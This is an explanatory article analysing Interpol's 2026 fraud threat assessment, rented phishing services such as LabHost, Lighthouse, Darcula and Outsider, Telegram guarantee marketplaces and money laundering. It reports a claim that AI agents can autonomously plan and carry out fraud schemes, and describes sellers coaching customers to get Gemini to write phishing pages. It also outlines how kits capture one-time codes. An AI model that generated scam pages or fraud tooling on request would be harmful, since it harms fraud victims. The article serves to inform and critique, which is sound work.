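# Fraud-as-a-service and generative AI: Interpol's 2026 claim that scams now need little skill

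## What did Interpol say in March 2026?

Fraud-as-a-service is the sale or rental of ready-made tools, data, labour or money laundering to fraudsters. A customer may rent a set of fake bank pages, buy a list of phone numbers or pay a specialist to move stolen money. Interpol, the international police organisation, has argued since at least 2024 that such services, together with artificial intelligence (AI), let people commit frauds they could not have managed alone. It makes this argument most fully in its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), the second edition of a survey first published in 2024.

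Interpol has 196 member countries and a General Secretariat in Lyon, France. It keeps shared databases on criminals and crimes, carries requests between national police forces and gives them forensic and analytical support. It published the assessment on 16 March 2026, the first day of the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna, which it organised with the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Interpol (2026) counted more than 1,300 participants from governments, police forces, companies and civil society.

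### How Interpol made the assessment

A threat assessment is a police judgement about which crimes do the most damage and how they will probably develop. Police chiefs use it to decide where to put investigators and money. It combines crime statistics, which count recorded offences, with intelligence and opinion. Interpol ranks crimes using weighted scores for the capability, reach and impact of the criminals behind them. This method places financial fraud among the five most serious threats worldwide, along with money laundering and the trade in cocaine, heroin and synthetic drugs.

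Interpol drew on its own records and intelligence, data from member countries, public sources, and input from international organisations, academics and companies. The United Kingdom partly funded the work. Some of the best-known numbers come from outside Interpol, including the estimate of USD 442 billion in global losses for 2025, which is from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. Police intelligence mostly stays confidential, so outside readers can check only the claims for which Interpol cites a published source.

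Police forces use Interpol's Notices and Diffusions to circulate alerts and requests for help with a suspect or a case. The number concerning fraud rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Interpol presents this rise as a sign of better police cooperation in its key findings, and as a sign of the scale of the crisis in a later chapter. Both explanations may be right, but the count alone can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

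Interpol also warns in its disclaimer that the text was not formally edited and does not necessarily reflect the views of Interpol or its members. It uses similar wording in other publications. The lack of formal editing matters here because the footnote to the most specific passage on unskilled offenders contains a wrong number.

### What counts as fraud

Interpol defines financial fraud as illegal activity that seeks financial gain by deceiving a person or an entity, to the victim's detriment. A footnote limits the scope to fraud against individuals and private bodies, so the assessment excludes false tax returns and false benefit claims, even when they involve AI or hired services. The main types below overlap a good deal in practice.

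| Type | How it works | What Interpol reports for 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | The criminal impersonates an executive or supplier by email so that a company sends money | The type that Interpol heard of most often, chiefly from Asia-Pacific and Europe |
| Advance-payment fraud | The victim pays up front for goods, a job, a prize or an inheritance that does not exist or is worth far less | Africa is a primary target |
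| Impersonation fraud | The criminal poses as an official, a company or an acquaintance, and usually frightens the victim | Fake kidnappings with AI-made images; malicious QR codes |
| Identity fraud | The criminal obtains someone's personal data and misuses it for money | More synthetic identities, which mix real and invented personal data |
| Insurance fraud | A person deceives an insurer in an application or a claim | Growth in car and medical claims, with Europe the main target |
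| Investment fraud | The victim puts money into a fake or misleading venture, often through an app that the criminal controls | Some of the highest losses to individuals |
| Romance fraud | The criminal feigns a relationship and then invents an emergency | African countries report a shift towards sextortion and romance baiting |
| Romance baiting | The criminal wins the victim's affection online and then steers them into a fake investment | Spread from Southeast Asia to Africa, Latin America and Europe |
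| Sextortion | The criminal threatens to publish explicit images, real or AI-made | Reports rose in every region |

Many of these frauds begin with phishing, in which a message or website imitates a trusted source to steal data. A phishing kit contains fake web pages and software that collects victims' passwords, codes or card details. Criminals can buy kits and other supplies on a guarantee marketplace, usually on a messaging app, where the operator holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The proceeds often pass through a money mule, a person whose bank account is used to move stolen money. Some frauds come from scam centres, where many people, often victims of trafficking, carry out online fraud. Interpol uses the term polycriminality for groups that commit several kinds of crime at once.

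Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model is generative AI that reads and writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. An AI agent, which Interpol calls "agentic AI", is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. A deepfake is AI-made audio, images or video that imitates a real person. Developers use training and filters to make their models refuse harmful requests, and these protections are usually called guardrails. A jailbreak is a way to bypass them.

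### The passages on skill

Interpol discusses the ease of committing fraud in its introduction, its technology chapter, two of its regional chapters and its profile of offenders, and the wording varies in ways that matter. The skill barrier is the knowledge and ability a person needs to commit a given fraud. A lack of money, equipment or contacts can also keep people out, and Interpol often doesn't specify which of these it means by "barriers to entry".

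In the introduction, Interpol credits generative AI alone with lowering the barriers to fraud. It writes that criminals now use deepfakes and automated models to deceive people very realistically and to create synthetic identities on a large scale. It cites no source for this. The passage implies that newcomers have entered fraud, but its examples could equally describe experienced groups with better tools.

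Interpol gives a longer list of causes in the technology chapter, where it says that AI tools, large language models, cryptocurrencies and fraud-as-a-service platforms "have collectively lowered barriers to entry". It cites published sources for several nearby claims, including its estimate that AI-assisted fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud, but none for this one. It also groups the causes together without indicating how much each contributes. Cryptocurrency, for example, makes it easier to move money but does little to help someone who cannot write a convincing email.

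Interpol addresses skill directly only in the chapter on Africa. Since some online vendors offer fraud-as-a-service, it writes, "even less tech-proficient criminals can now launch sophisticated AI-powered frauds". Again it cites no source, and it describes no case of such a criminal. The same chapter does describe in detail a fraud that Interpol calls low-tech. In West and Central Africa, trafficking networks recruit students and unemployed people aged 16 to 25 with false promises of jobs or study, then force them to draw their own families and friends into pyramid schemes. The schemes use messaging apps and mobile money, and Interpol mentions no AI in them. Some frauds therefore needed little technical skill to begin with, and they depend on access to people who trust the recruiter.

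The most specific passage is in the chapter on Asia and the Pacific, under business email compromise. Interpol writes that fraud-as-a-service platforms now run on generative AI, including language models, and let "low-skill actors" mount professional campaigns with little effort. It says the platforms supply automated phishing websites, fake payment gateways and fake testimonials generated by bots. The passage has a footnote mark numbered 40, but the notes in the assessment stop at 37. The only note on that page is number 35, which refers to an earlier Interpol publication and is very probably the one intended.

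That publication is Interpol's *Asia and South Pacific Cyberthreat Assessment Report*, published in August 2024, which mostly describes events of 2023. Interpol based it on its own operational data, a 40-question survey of member countries, and contributions from five security companies. Its statement about unskilled offenders concerns Classiscam, a network that operates on the messaging app Telegram and supplies fake advertisements and web pages. According to Interpol, an associate of the network only had to give a chatbot a link to the fraudulent product, and the chatbot then produced a full set of phishing tools, with links to fake courier services, payment pages and refund processes. Interpol concluded that "less-capable cybercriminals" could now run campaigns that had been beyond them. Its source for how the chatbot worked was a press release by Group-IB, one of the five contributing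 companies.

In a separate discussion of business email compromise, Interpol's 2024 publication cites Microsoft's observation that attackers use automated platforms that sell templates, hosting and other services for such attacks on an industrial scale. Interpol does not describe the buyers as unskilled. Those Microsoft observed then bought internet addresses near the victim's location so that their logins would not look suspicious, which suggests they knew at least something about how companies detect intruders.

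Interpol was more cautious about generative AI in the 2024 text than in the 2026 passage. In 2024 it expected phishing to increase as the platforms "begin to integrate" generative AI, and called a link between the platforms' growth and better language models "likely". It did treat the integration as a fact in one sentence, and some countries reported in the questionnaire that they had seen AI-written phishing emails. Still, Interpol discussed low-skill offenders, email-fraud platforms and AI-powered services in different parts of the 2024 text, and presented them as one phenomenon in 2026.

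Interpol may have had newer intelligence for this that it did not cite. Eighteen months passed between the two publications, and AI tools improved a great deal in that time. But if the 2024 publication is the source, it supports only the narrower statement that one well-documented service let people with little skill run fake-sale scams, and that comparable services existed for business email compromise.

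The offender profile, however, describes criminals who commit financial fraud as "poly-criminal, highly-organized, skilled and adaptable". It summarises data from member countries and Interpol's operational units on attributes such as expertise, adaptability and financial resources. These criminals have only moderate access to money and materials, which Interpol takes as a likely sign of low barriers to entry, here meaning that a fraud costs little to start. As an example, Interpol describes a South American group that took over victims' phone lines to intercept bank codes, ordered credit cards in their names and employed a technician to forge fingerprints with laser equipment.

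Offenders as a group can be skilled even if fraud now takes less skill. Skilled people may build the tools and less skilled people rent them, which is roughly how Classiscam worked. Interpol may also see more of the skilled offenders, because the groups that come to its attention have usually crossed borders and stolen large sums. A beginner who defrauds neighbours with a rented kit would appear in local police files, if anywhere. The customers Interpol describes most concretely, in its technology chapter, are groups that run scam centres in Southeast Asia, not beginners. They buy phishing kits from networks in Eastern Europe and use networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

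### An older claim and a newer one

Interpol had already made the argument about skill two years earlier. In its press release for the first edition, dated 11 March 2024, Interpol (2024) wrote that AI, large language models and cryptocurrencies, combined with phishing- and ransomware-as-a-service, had led to more professional fraud "without the need for advanced technical skills" and at relatively little cost. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The second edition uses the same basic reasoning, but replaces those two kinds of service with the broader term fraud-as-a-service and adds a market for deepfakes.

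The second edition also claims that AI agents "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes", from researching the victims to wording a ransom note. It cites as an example a report that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2025, so this part cannot have come from the first edition. Interpol makes this claim in a separate passage from its claim about unskilled offenders and does not connect the two.

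Press coverage put Interpol's claims about fraud services and AI agents close together. ThePrint's *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026), a Press Trust of India wire story, reported that agents could run complete campaigns. A few paragraphs later, it said that fraud-as-a-service platforms and generative AI had "demolished" the barriers to entry, so that even low-skill individuals could run "hyper-realistic" campaigns. Interpol had written "lowered", and had used "hyper-realistic" in its introduction, about criminals in general, and "low-skill" in the Asia-Pacific chapter, about business email compromise. *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, in the trade publication Help Net Security, described the services and the agents in consecutive sentences. A reader of either article could easily conclude that a novice can now rent an AI that does everything.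 Interpol's own press release did little to correct that impression. It led with the agents and the profitability figure, and mentioned neither fraud-as-a-service nor low-skill offenders.

The two claims need different evidence. Showing that services lower the skill barrier requires evidence of what is for sale, who buys it and what the buyers could do before. A person who rents a phishing kit may still have to find victims, talk to them and get the money out. Showing that an agent can run a fraud alone requires a case in which it did so, and an account of how much a person had prepared. Either claim could be true without the other. A capable agent might need an expert to set it up, in which case it would multiply the output of skilled criminals without helping novices.

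Interpol has since returned to the subject several times. In June, when it released a successor to the 2024 Asia-Pacific publication, Interpol (2026) quoted its cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, on criminals who use AI and ransomware-as-a-service "on an industrial scale", a point about volume. In August, Interpol (2026) linked AI to 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa, in a report that drew on a survey of 36 countries. That figure measures how often AI is involved but doesn't show how skilled its users are. The closest restatement came on 18 October, at the start of an awareness campaign on deepfakes, when Interpol (2026) wrote that generative AI applications no longer require "significant technical skills or investment". This describes using the software, and someone who can easily make a convincing fake voice may still fail at the other steps of a fraud.

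### The forecast

For its outlook, Interpol asked member countries how they expected fraud at home to change over the next three to five years, on a scale from disappearing to increasing significantly. They also rated the harm they expected to the economy, society, health, governance and security, from none to severe. Interpol weighted the answers and combined them into risk levels, but it does not give the weights or the number of countries that replied.

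| Region | Rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions, 2024 to 2025 | Overall risk | What countries expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 54% | High | Significant escalation |
| Africa | 60% | High | Significant escalation |
| Europe | 69% | High | Escalation |
| Asia and the Pacific | 47% | Moderate | Increase |
| Americas and the Caribbean | 40% | Moderate | Increase |
| Middle East and North Africa | 17% | Moderate | Stabilisation |

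Only two of the five regions thus share the global rating of "high". This is somewhat surprising for Asia and the Pacific, where Interpol locates both the original scam centres and its clearest example of services for low-skill offenders. Every region, however, rates the risk to the economy as high. All of these levels are based on what police and governments expect rather than extrapolated from a measured trend in offences.

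In its key findings, Interpol attributes the expected escalation "mainly" to the wider availability of AI technology and low barriers to entry. This explanation seems to be Interpol's own, because the questions it describes asked countries about the trend and the harm, not the causes. It also doesn't fit well with the forecast from countries in the Middle East and North Africa, which expect fraud to level off even though online sellers can reach customers there as they can elsewhere.

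## What does a customer of fraud-as-a-service buy?

Police and prosecutors have documented phishing services better than any other product. For a weekly or monthly fee, the customer can use a phishing kit and get technical support. Interpol also lists other products, including fake trading platforms and encrypted communications, but describes them only briefly.

A phishing service does most of the technical work. The customer may still have to choose whom to target, talk victims into larger payments and turn stolen card numbers into money. Other criminals sell help with some of these tasks.

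### From home-made tools to rented services

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe the cybercriminals of the 1980s and early 1990s as a tiny population of fairly skilled enthusiasts who met on bulletin boards and wrote their own tools. They tried to break into company and government networks, often with surprising success. Attacks were few, but some did a lot of damage.

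The World Wide Web brought many more people into hacking during the 1990s. Newcomers, known as "skids", began by running tools that others had written, with little understanding of how they worked. Unskilled people have therefore used other people's criminal software for about thirty years. Hughes and colleagues compare the skids to apprentices, who were expected to learn the trade in time.

Then a market grew up for the tools themselves. They were hard to configure and run, so a second market developed in helping buyers use them. As the tools improved and became more standardised, sellers found it more profitable to sell access and support together. Criminologists call this model cybercrime-as-a-service, and fraud-as-a-service applies it to fraud.

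Hughes and colleagues attribute the change to economic incentives, some of which are easy to see. A buyer can copy and resell a file, but a seller who controls the software can cut off anyone who stops paying. Fake websites also disappear quickly once banks and hosting companies notice them, so customers have a reason to keep paying for new ones. The phishing kit 16shop, in use by 2019, was a halfway stage. It ran on servers at ordinary hosting companies but needed a licence key, and the security company Trend Micro found phishing sites whose keys had expired.

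From the 2000s, cybercrime went through what Hughes and colleagues call an industrial transition. Some groups specialised in breaking into computer systems and others in renting out botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Low-paid employees with almost no technical skill could operate some of the tools. Administration, dealing with customers and cashing out (turning stolen data into money) remained hard to automate, and this work was mostly dull. This history covers the online underground but not large organised crime groups, so it describes people who rent phishing kits better than groups that run scam centres.

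### LabHost, from subscription to stolen money

LabHost, a self-described "one-stop shop for phishing", opened in 2021, and police closed it in April 2024. It is unusually well documented because Zak Coyne, the Englishman who created and ran it, pleaded guilty, and a Manchester court jailed him in April 2025. The fullest accounts are the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed* and *LabHost takedown* by Trend Micro, which had helped police investigate since June 2023.

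A new customer first chose a membership and paid for it in bitcoin. Discounts aside, these were the terms.

| Membership | Price per month | Organisations imitated | Fake pages allowed at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | USD 179 | Dozens in Canada | 3 |
| Premium | USD 249 | Dozens in the United States, plus the Canadian ones | 20 |
| World | USD 300 | More than 70 pages for other countries | 10, counted separately |

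The customer then picked a template. The Record reported that Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 170 fake websites to choose from. They imitated banks, postal services, toll operators and companies such as Spotify. Customers could choose which details a page collected, from a date of birth to a card PIN, and could order a new page for a brand LabHost did not yet cover.

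A fake page needs a server to run on. According to Trend Micro, LabHost's customers supplied a virtual private server, which is rented space on a computer in a data centre, and LabHost installed the pages there automatically. The Record's summary of Europol's findings instead lists hosting as part of the subscription. In both accounts, customers did not need to know how to set up a website.

LabHost also had a tool called LabSend for sending text messages based on templates. Trend Micro thinks the messages probably went out through a farm of mobile phones kept for the purpose. In its example, a person in Ireland received a text about a customs charge on a parcel. The link led to a copy of the Irish post office's website, which asked for a name and address and then for card details. To avoid raising suspicion, the charge was small and the questions were spread over several screens. The customer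 didn't have to speak to the victim at this stage, because the template supplied the persuasive wording.

Many banks also require a one-time code before they allow a login or payment. LabHost's tool LabRat got around this by placing the fake page between the victim and the real bank. It passed the victim's details to the bank and captured the code when the victim entered it. Security researchers call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack. According to Trend Micro, the rival service Tycoon 2FA, which appeared in August 2023 and has had about 2,000 users, uses the same method. It also steals session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website.

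Whatever the victim typed appeared on the customer's dashboard, along with an alert. The customer could read the details there or export them in bulk, and could see statistics on how well each campaign was doing. Customers with any membership could ask for technical support on Telegram, and Coyne gave some of it himself.

At this point the customer had data but no money. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the customer could sell the data to other criminals or use it to commit fraud, such as authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the victim to make a bank transfer. A caller who knows the victim's address and card number can more easily pass for their bank, but still has to be convincing and needs an account to receive the money, such as a money mule's. Neither the prosecutors nor Trend Micro mentions mule accounts or trained callers among the things LabHost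 supplied.

Counts of LabHost's customers differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Police Lead Disruption of £1m Phishing-as-a-Service Site LabHost* reported that London's Metropolitan Police cited 2,000 paying users and about £1 million in fees, while SecureWorld (2024) reported around 10,000 users. The fees average roughly USD 125 each across 10,000 users, which is less than one month of the cheapest membership, so many of them probably never paid for a full month. If there were 2,000 users, the average is about USD 625, enough for two and a half months at the average monthly price of USD 249 that The Record reported. Paying customers therefore don't seem to have stayed long on average. Some may have needed only one short campaign, and others may have found the service unprofitable.

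LabHost had one million or more victims in 91 countries, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, which estimates their losses at £100 million or more, around a hundred times the fees LabHost earned. That averages about £100 per victim, which suggests that many people gave away their details without losing money. The service collected 480,000 card numbers and 64,000 PINs, according to BBC News' *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed*. Most accounts put the number of fake sites at about 40,000, but the Estonian Information System Authority's *Phishers caught on the hook* says investigators found at least 66,000.

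BBC News also reported that many subscribers had no technical skills, but didn't explain how this was established. The claim is believable because the service, as Trend Micro described it, didn't require customers to write code. It is harder to tell how well the unskilled customers did. The losses average £50,000 per paying subscriber, but a few experienced fraudsters could account for most of the total.

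### Lighthouse and the work of cashing out

Lighthouse, a China-based service best known for fake road-toll texts, did more than LabHost to help customers get the money. Most of what the public knows about it comes from security researchers and a lawsuit Google filed in New York in November 2025 against 25 unnamed people. These are allegations, whereas Coyne admitted his part in LabHost. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Google alleged Lighthouse offered more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations and had harmed more than a million people in 120 countries. Customers could buy a weekly, monthly, seasonal, annual or permanent licence, according to a passage from the complaint in Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites* (2025).

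When a victim entered a card number on a Lighthouse page, the software tried to add the card to an Apple or Google mobile wallet. The bank then sent the victim a one-time code to confirm this. The page presented the code as necessary to complete the payment, but entering it added the card to the criminals' phone. The criminals could use the phone to pay in shops or sell the phone loaded with several stolen cards.

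People still had to do much of this by hand. Codes usually expire within minutes, so somebody had to be at the phones while victims responded. Krebs on Security adds that the groups sent people to countries such as Singapore and Australia to buy goods with the stolen wallets. The network of Chinese services that includes Lighthouse boasted of more than 300 "front desk staff" worldwide, mainly to support the fraud and cashing out.

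Google's complaint divides the people around Lighthouse into five groups. Developers supplied the software, data brokers provided lists of people to target, and spammers offered the means to send bulk texts. A theft group turned the stolen data into money, and administrators ran the Telegram channels and recruited there. A customer could get help with nearly every stage, but had to find the right partners and work with them. According to the complaint, the schemes could make money only if these groups worked together. Google had a legal reason to stress this, because it was suing under a racketeering law that applies to organised enterprises, but the claim is consistent with what researchers saw of the phones and the staff.

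The toll texts also show that it can be hard to tell from a victim's text message who supplied the software, because several sellers may stock the same templates. Krebs on Security describes the toll texts as a Lighthouse product. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) attributes the campaign against customers of E-ZPass, the American toll system, to a group called Darcula. A third Chinese service, Outsider, also had E-ZPass templates.

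### Fake trading platforms and other products

A fake trading platform is the app or website behind many investment frauds. Interpol explains that the criminals can make it show inflated profits. They often pay back the victim's first investment with a supposed gain, which makes the scheme look sound, then block access once the victim has put in more. Interpol says criminal marketplaces sell such platforms alongside phishing tools and money laundering, but it gives no prices or sellers' names in that passage.

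Renting a platform would spare the buyer from building an app and inventing believable market data, but it would do little to bring in investors. In romance baiting, the offender still has to find and court each victim, which can take a long time, though the marketplaces also advertise chatbots for that stage. An investment scam therefore leaves the buyer with much more persuading to do than a parcel text does, even if the software is just as easy to rent.

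A fake payment gateway poses as the service that passes an online shopper's card details to the bank, and collects them for a criminal. Lighthouse supplied something similar. Its customers could create many fake shops and advertise them on Google through accounts paid for with stolen cards. At checkout, the shop took the victim's card number and then the one-time code. Ford Merrill, a security researcher who has followed these groups for years, told Krebs on Security that the shops had an advantage over scam texts because victims found them by searching for a product and the sites stayed up longer before anyone reported them.

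Automated testimonials can make a fake shop or investment look established, but somebody still has to bring the victim to the page. Criminals use encrypted communications to protect their contact with each other, and Coyne advised LabHost's subscribers over an encrypted messaging service. Some suppliers sell communications as a separate product. Hughes and colleagues cite Encrochat, an encrypted phone system, and note that specialists usually build such systems by adapting existing technology and then sell them to other criminals.

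The table sets out how the work is divided for each product.

| Product | Work it saves the buyer | Work it leaves to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing service | Making fake pages, collecting the data and often capturing one-time codes | Using the data in time and moving the money; with some services, sending the messages |
| List of targets | Finding names and phone numbers | Contacting and deceiving the people on it |
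| Bulk text messaging | Buying and running many phones | Choosing the targets and using what they send back |
| Fake trading platform | Building the app and its invented profits | Finding investors, winning their trust and moving their deposits |
| Fake shop or payment gateway | Building a checkout that collects card details | Attracting shoppers and using the cards |
| Automated testimonials | Writing and posting favourable reviews | Bringing victims to the page and moving the money |
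| Encrypted communications | Setting up a private channel to partners | The fraud itself |

Moving the money appears so often in the last column because a payment leaves a trail and banks can stop it. A buyer can hire a launderer, but that is a separate purchase, and the buyer has to trust a stranger with the proceeds.

### What generative AI added in 2025 and 2026

Most of these products existed before generative AI became widely available. 16shop was in use by 2019, and LabHost opened about a year before ChatGPT's release. The Crown Prosecution Service, Trend Micro and BBC News mention no AI feature in LabHost. Its templates, support desk and ability to capture codes were enough to attract customers without technical skills.

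The phishing service Darcula can be compared before and after it added AI. Customers rented its software, Magic Cat, for a few hundred US dollars a week, according to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*. The developer reportedly did not handle card data himself. Customers sent the messages from their own racks of phones, and some boasted of sending tens of thousands a day. They also used card terminals to charge the stolen cards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims*. Over seven months from late 2023 to mid-2024, people clicked on the links 13 million times and entered the details of about 884,000 cards. Infosecurity Magazine reported about 600 criminal groups among the users, while heise online reported 600 people.

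In February 2025, before the AI feature arrived, Darcula's developers were preparing a version that could copy any brand's website at the click of a button, according to *The Bleeding Edge of Phishing* by the security company Netcraft. It used browser automation, in which a program opens a web page and works through it as a person would. Netcraft noted that this made it practical to impersonate small and regional brands, which earlier kits had mostly ignored because the expected profit was too small.

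Darcula added generative AI on 23 April 2025. Customers could now have it write a form in any language, for example to collect an address, and translate it to match the copied page. *Darcula Adds GenAI to Phishing Toolkit* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Netcraft as saying that this "lowers the technical barrier for creating phishing pages". It probably does, but the barrier was already low, because customers could copy a website with one click and did not need to program. The AI mainly helped with the remaining adjustments and with languages the customer did not speak, which could matter a good deal to someone targeting another country.

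When Google sued Outsider's makers in June 2026, the kit cost USD 88 a week or USD 200 a month and came with more than 290 templates, according to The Hacker News (2026). The monthly price was about the same as that of LabHost's cheaper memberships. The kit could request one-time codes and PINs from victims on demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*. Customers used AI tools separately from the kit. The sellers gave them written instructions and a tutorial video on getting Gemini, Google's own model, and other AI tools to write the code for a web page. The customer then loaded that code into Outsider, which turned it into a working phishing site.

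Customers could in this way make "convincing duplicates of virtually any legitimate website in minutes", according to Google's complaint, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*. This helps when the menu lacks a particular bank or shop. LabHost had already met that need by taking orders for new pages, so the AI replaced a developer's time more than a skill the customer would otherwise have needed. Google also said in its public statement that the group used Gemini to help send texts on a massive scale. However, the instructions that journalists described from the complaint cover only how to make web pages, and a separate spammer group provided the tools for sending messages.

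Estimates of the damage vary widely. The FBI linked Outsider to 3.87 million stolen cards and USD 1.9 billion in losses since July 2023. Google cited hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions" in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*. The FBI's total is about USD 490 per card, so the agency may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard figure of roughly USD 500 instead of adding up reported losses. Google connected 9,000 fake websites to the kit between November 2025 and April 2026, but its published figures do not separate the sites customers made with AI from those that used the ready-made templates.

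## How do the criminal marketplaces work?

Interpol describes "peer-to-peer" marketplaces that act as full-service hubs for fraud, with products ranging from phishing tools to grooming chatbots and money laundering, but it does not name them or cite a source. The description best fits a group of Chinese-language guarantee marketplaces on Telegram, especially Huione Guarantee, Tudou Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee.

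### The marketplaces that fit

Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang Guarantee, opened in 2021 as part of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. *Inflection Point*, an April 2025 study by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), covers the marketplace. As quoted in FullyCrypto's *Crypto Crime Rings Have Globalized, UN Warns*, UNODC listed fraud kits, stolen data, malware, "AI-driven tools" and money laundering among the things for sale. Interpol cites the UNODC study in its chapter on the Americas, but about scam centres recruiting Spanish and Portuguese speakers, so it had access to this account of a marketplace but may not have used it.

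The US Justice Department gave a similar account in June 2026, alleging that people used Huione Guarantee's channels to discuss stolen card and identity data, procuring people for trafficking, and getting help to launder money from romance and investment scams.

In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, explains that a scam operator needs people to target, the means to contact and deceive them, and a way to move the money. Guarantee marketplaces have vendors for all three. Some vendors also sell tasers and electrified shackles, which scam centres use on trafficked workers, so at least part of the trade serves large criminal organisations.

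Interpol's list matches these accounts well, except that the accounts mention AI tools and deepfakes but not chatbots for grooming victims. The term "peer-to-peer" fits less well. Recorded Future's *Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces* uses it for deals that criminals make directly with each other or through an outside escrow service, whereas the operator of a guarantee marketplace handles the payment itself.

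Phishing kits may also be a small part of what these marketplaces sell. When Recorded Future searched a newer marketplace, Dabai Guarantee, the word for "data" returned ten trading groups and the word for "phishing" returned only one. That is limited evidence, but LabHost and Lighthouse also dealt with their customers directly, and a seller with an established brand has less need of a guarantor.

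### How a deal goes through

A vendor first pays the operator a security deposit in USDT, a stablecoin issued by the company Tether. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, which for USDT is one US dollar. According to Flare's *The Prehistory of Chinese-Language Guarantee Marketplaces*, a vendor who cheats a buyer loses the deposit.

The operator then opens a numbered public group on Telegram for the vendor. On Dabai, the group's description lists the deposit amount, the trading rules, the staff responsible and a cryptocurrency wallet reserved for the group. Customers find the group through a directory or the search function.

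Once buyer and vendor have agreed on terms, the operator holds the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery. At Dabai, employees called traders receive and release these payments. Other employees arbitrate when a deal goes wrong, and each case has a number they can use to look up the conversation and the transactions.

Escrow protects the buyer's payment for a particular deal, while the operator can use the vendor's deposit to compensate a customer whom the vendor has cheated. According to Recorded Future's *Tajin Group* (2026), most vendors deposit between a few hundred and a thousand USDT. That would cover little of the loss if a large deal failed, so Dabai guarantees only deals that its staff have registered in the group, and forbids vendors to use its name for private ones. Larger vendors deposit more. Tajin Group, which deals in phishing, stolen cards and laundering,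 claims to have deposited 208,848 USDT with Xinbi. Anyone who visits its channel can see that figure, so the deposit also works as an advertisement.

According to Flare, the operator's revenues include vendor deposits, transaction fees and paid promotional slots. Vendors can withdraw their deposits, so most of the lasting income presumably comes from the fees and advertising.

Criminals also use the marketplaces to hire people. The leader of one Dabai group put down a deposit of 485 USDT in March 2025, later raised to 1,000, and recruited teams to "sweep" goods in South Korea and Japan. Recorded Future thinks the teams used stolen card details, often loaded onto phones, to buy cosmetics, tobacco and Apple products, and to withdraw cash. Separate teams received and inspected the goods. The marketplace paid the teams when they had finished, so the teams did not have to deal with the leader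 directly. One payment was 10,629 USDT.

The members of a sweeping team only had to be allowed into the country, pass as tourists and follow instructions. This is one of the clearest examples of fraud work that needs little skill, and it did not depend on generative AI. Someone else had stolen the card data and planned the operation. The team did the part most likely to end in arrest, and the syndicates regard such people as expendable.

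### Why criminals pay a middleman

A buyer who pays for a stolen database and receives nothing cannot sue the seller or ask a card company for a refund. The seller also risks handing over the data and not being paid. Both sides hide their identities, so a cheat can return the next day under another name. A marketplace operator who handles thousands of deals has more to lose from cheating than the buyer or seller in a single deal.

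The operator could still disappear with everyone's money, which criminals call an exit scam. Recorded Future considers this a real possibility and thinks it could damage trust in guarantee marketplaces as a whole. Impostors are a more everyday problem. Dabai tells users that its staff never start a private chat, so anyone who starts one in its name is a fraudster.

Vendors are normally allowed to use only one guarantee marketplace at a time. Tajin Group followed this rule when it stopped trading on Dabai in April 2026 and moved to Xinbi around May. The rule probably makes good standing with the operator more valuable, because a vendor can't sell on a second marketplace as well. But the rule has not removed distrust between criminals. Tajin Group complained of trust problems with its former suppliers of stolen cards, as well as intense competition.

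Dark-web markets also deal with distrust through escrow and customer reviews, but their users need Tor, software that hides a person's location, and often have to encrypt their messages. Guarantee marketplaces use Telegram, an ordinary app that most Chinese-speaking criminals already have. Their operators keep many channels public to attract customers, which also lets researchers read the channels and Telegram delete them. Dabai's staff offer to restore lost groups.

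Members of a discussion forum can judge each other by their past posts, and some specialise, as users of the dark-web forum Dread do. They usually arrange deals in private. Small shops also each sell a few kinds of goods. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) summarises research by the security company Rapid7, which found that these shops together offer manuals, hijacked email servers, stolen logins and the business data needed for business email compromise. One shop often posts screenshots or test emails to prove that its stolen accounts work. A beginner could buy everything from these shops, but would have to know which parts to combine. A shop's stock list also doesn't show how many buyers are beginners.

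TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) argues that Xinbi lowered the barrier to entry for financial crime by guaranteeing transactions with few checks on who was trading. That barrier is mainly a lack of contacts and trust. A group that knew no launderer or data broker could find one quickly, but it would be no better at deceiving victims. The marketplaces also operate in Chinese and use a lot of criminal jargon, which Interpol doesn't mention, so they are of limited use to an inexperienced fraudster who reads only English.

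### Laundering as a purchased service

Fraudsters hire launderers because banks can stop a payment and the police can trace it. A launderer supplies accounts to receive the money, moves it on and returns most of it in a form the fraudster can use, often USDT. RUSI lists mule accounts, cryptocurrency transactions and online gambling among the methods.

The first account often belongs to a money mule. Interpol reports that in Asia and the Pacific some mules are unemployed young people. In the Middle East and North Africa, criminals have coerced victims of investment fraud into letting money stolen from other victims pass through their accounts. European police see more use of mule accounts in the victim's own country, because a domestic transfer is less likely to alert the bank than one sent abroad.

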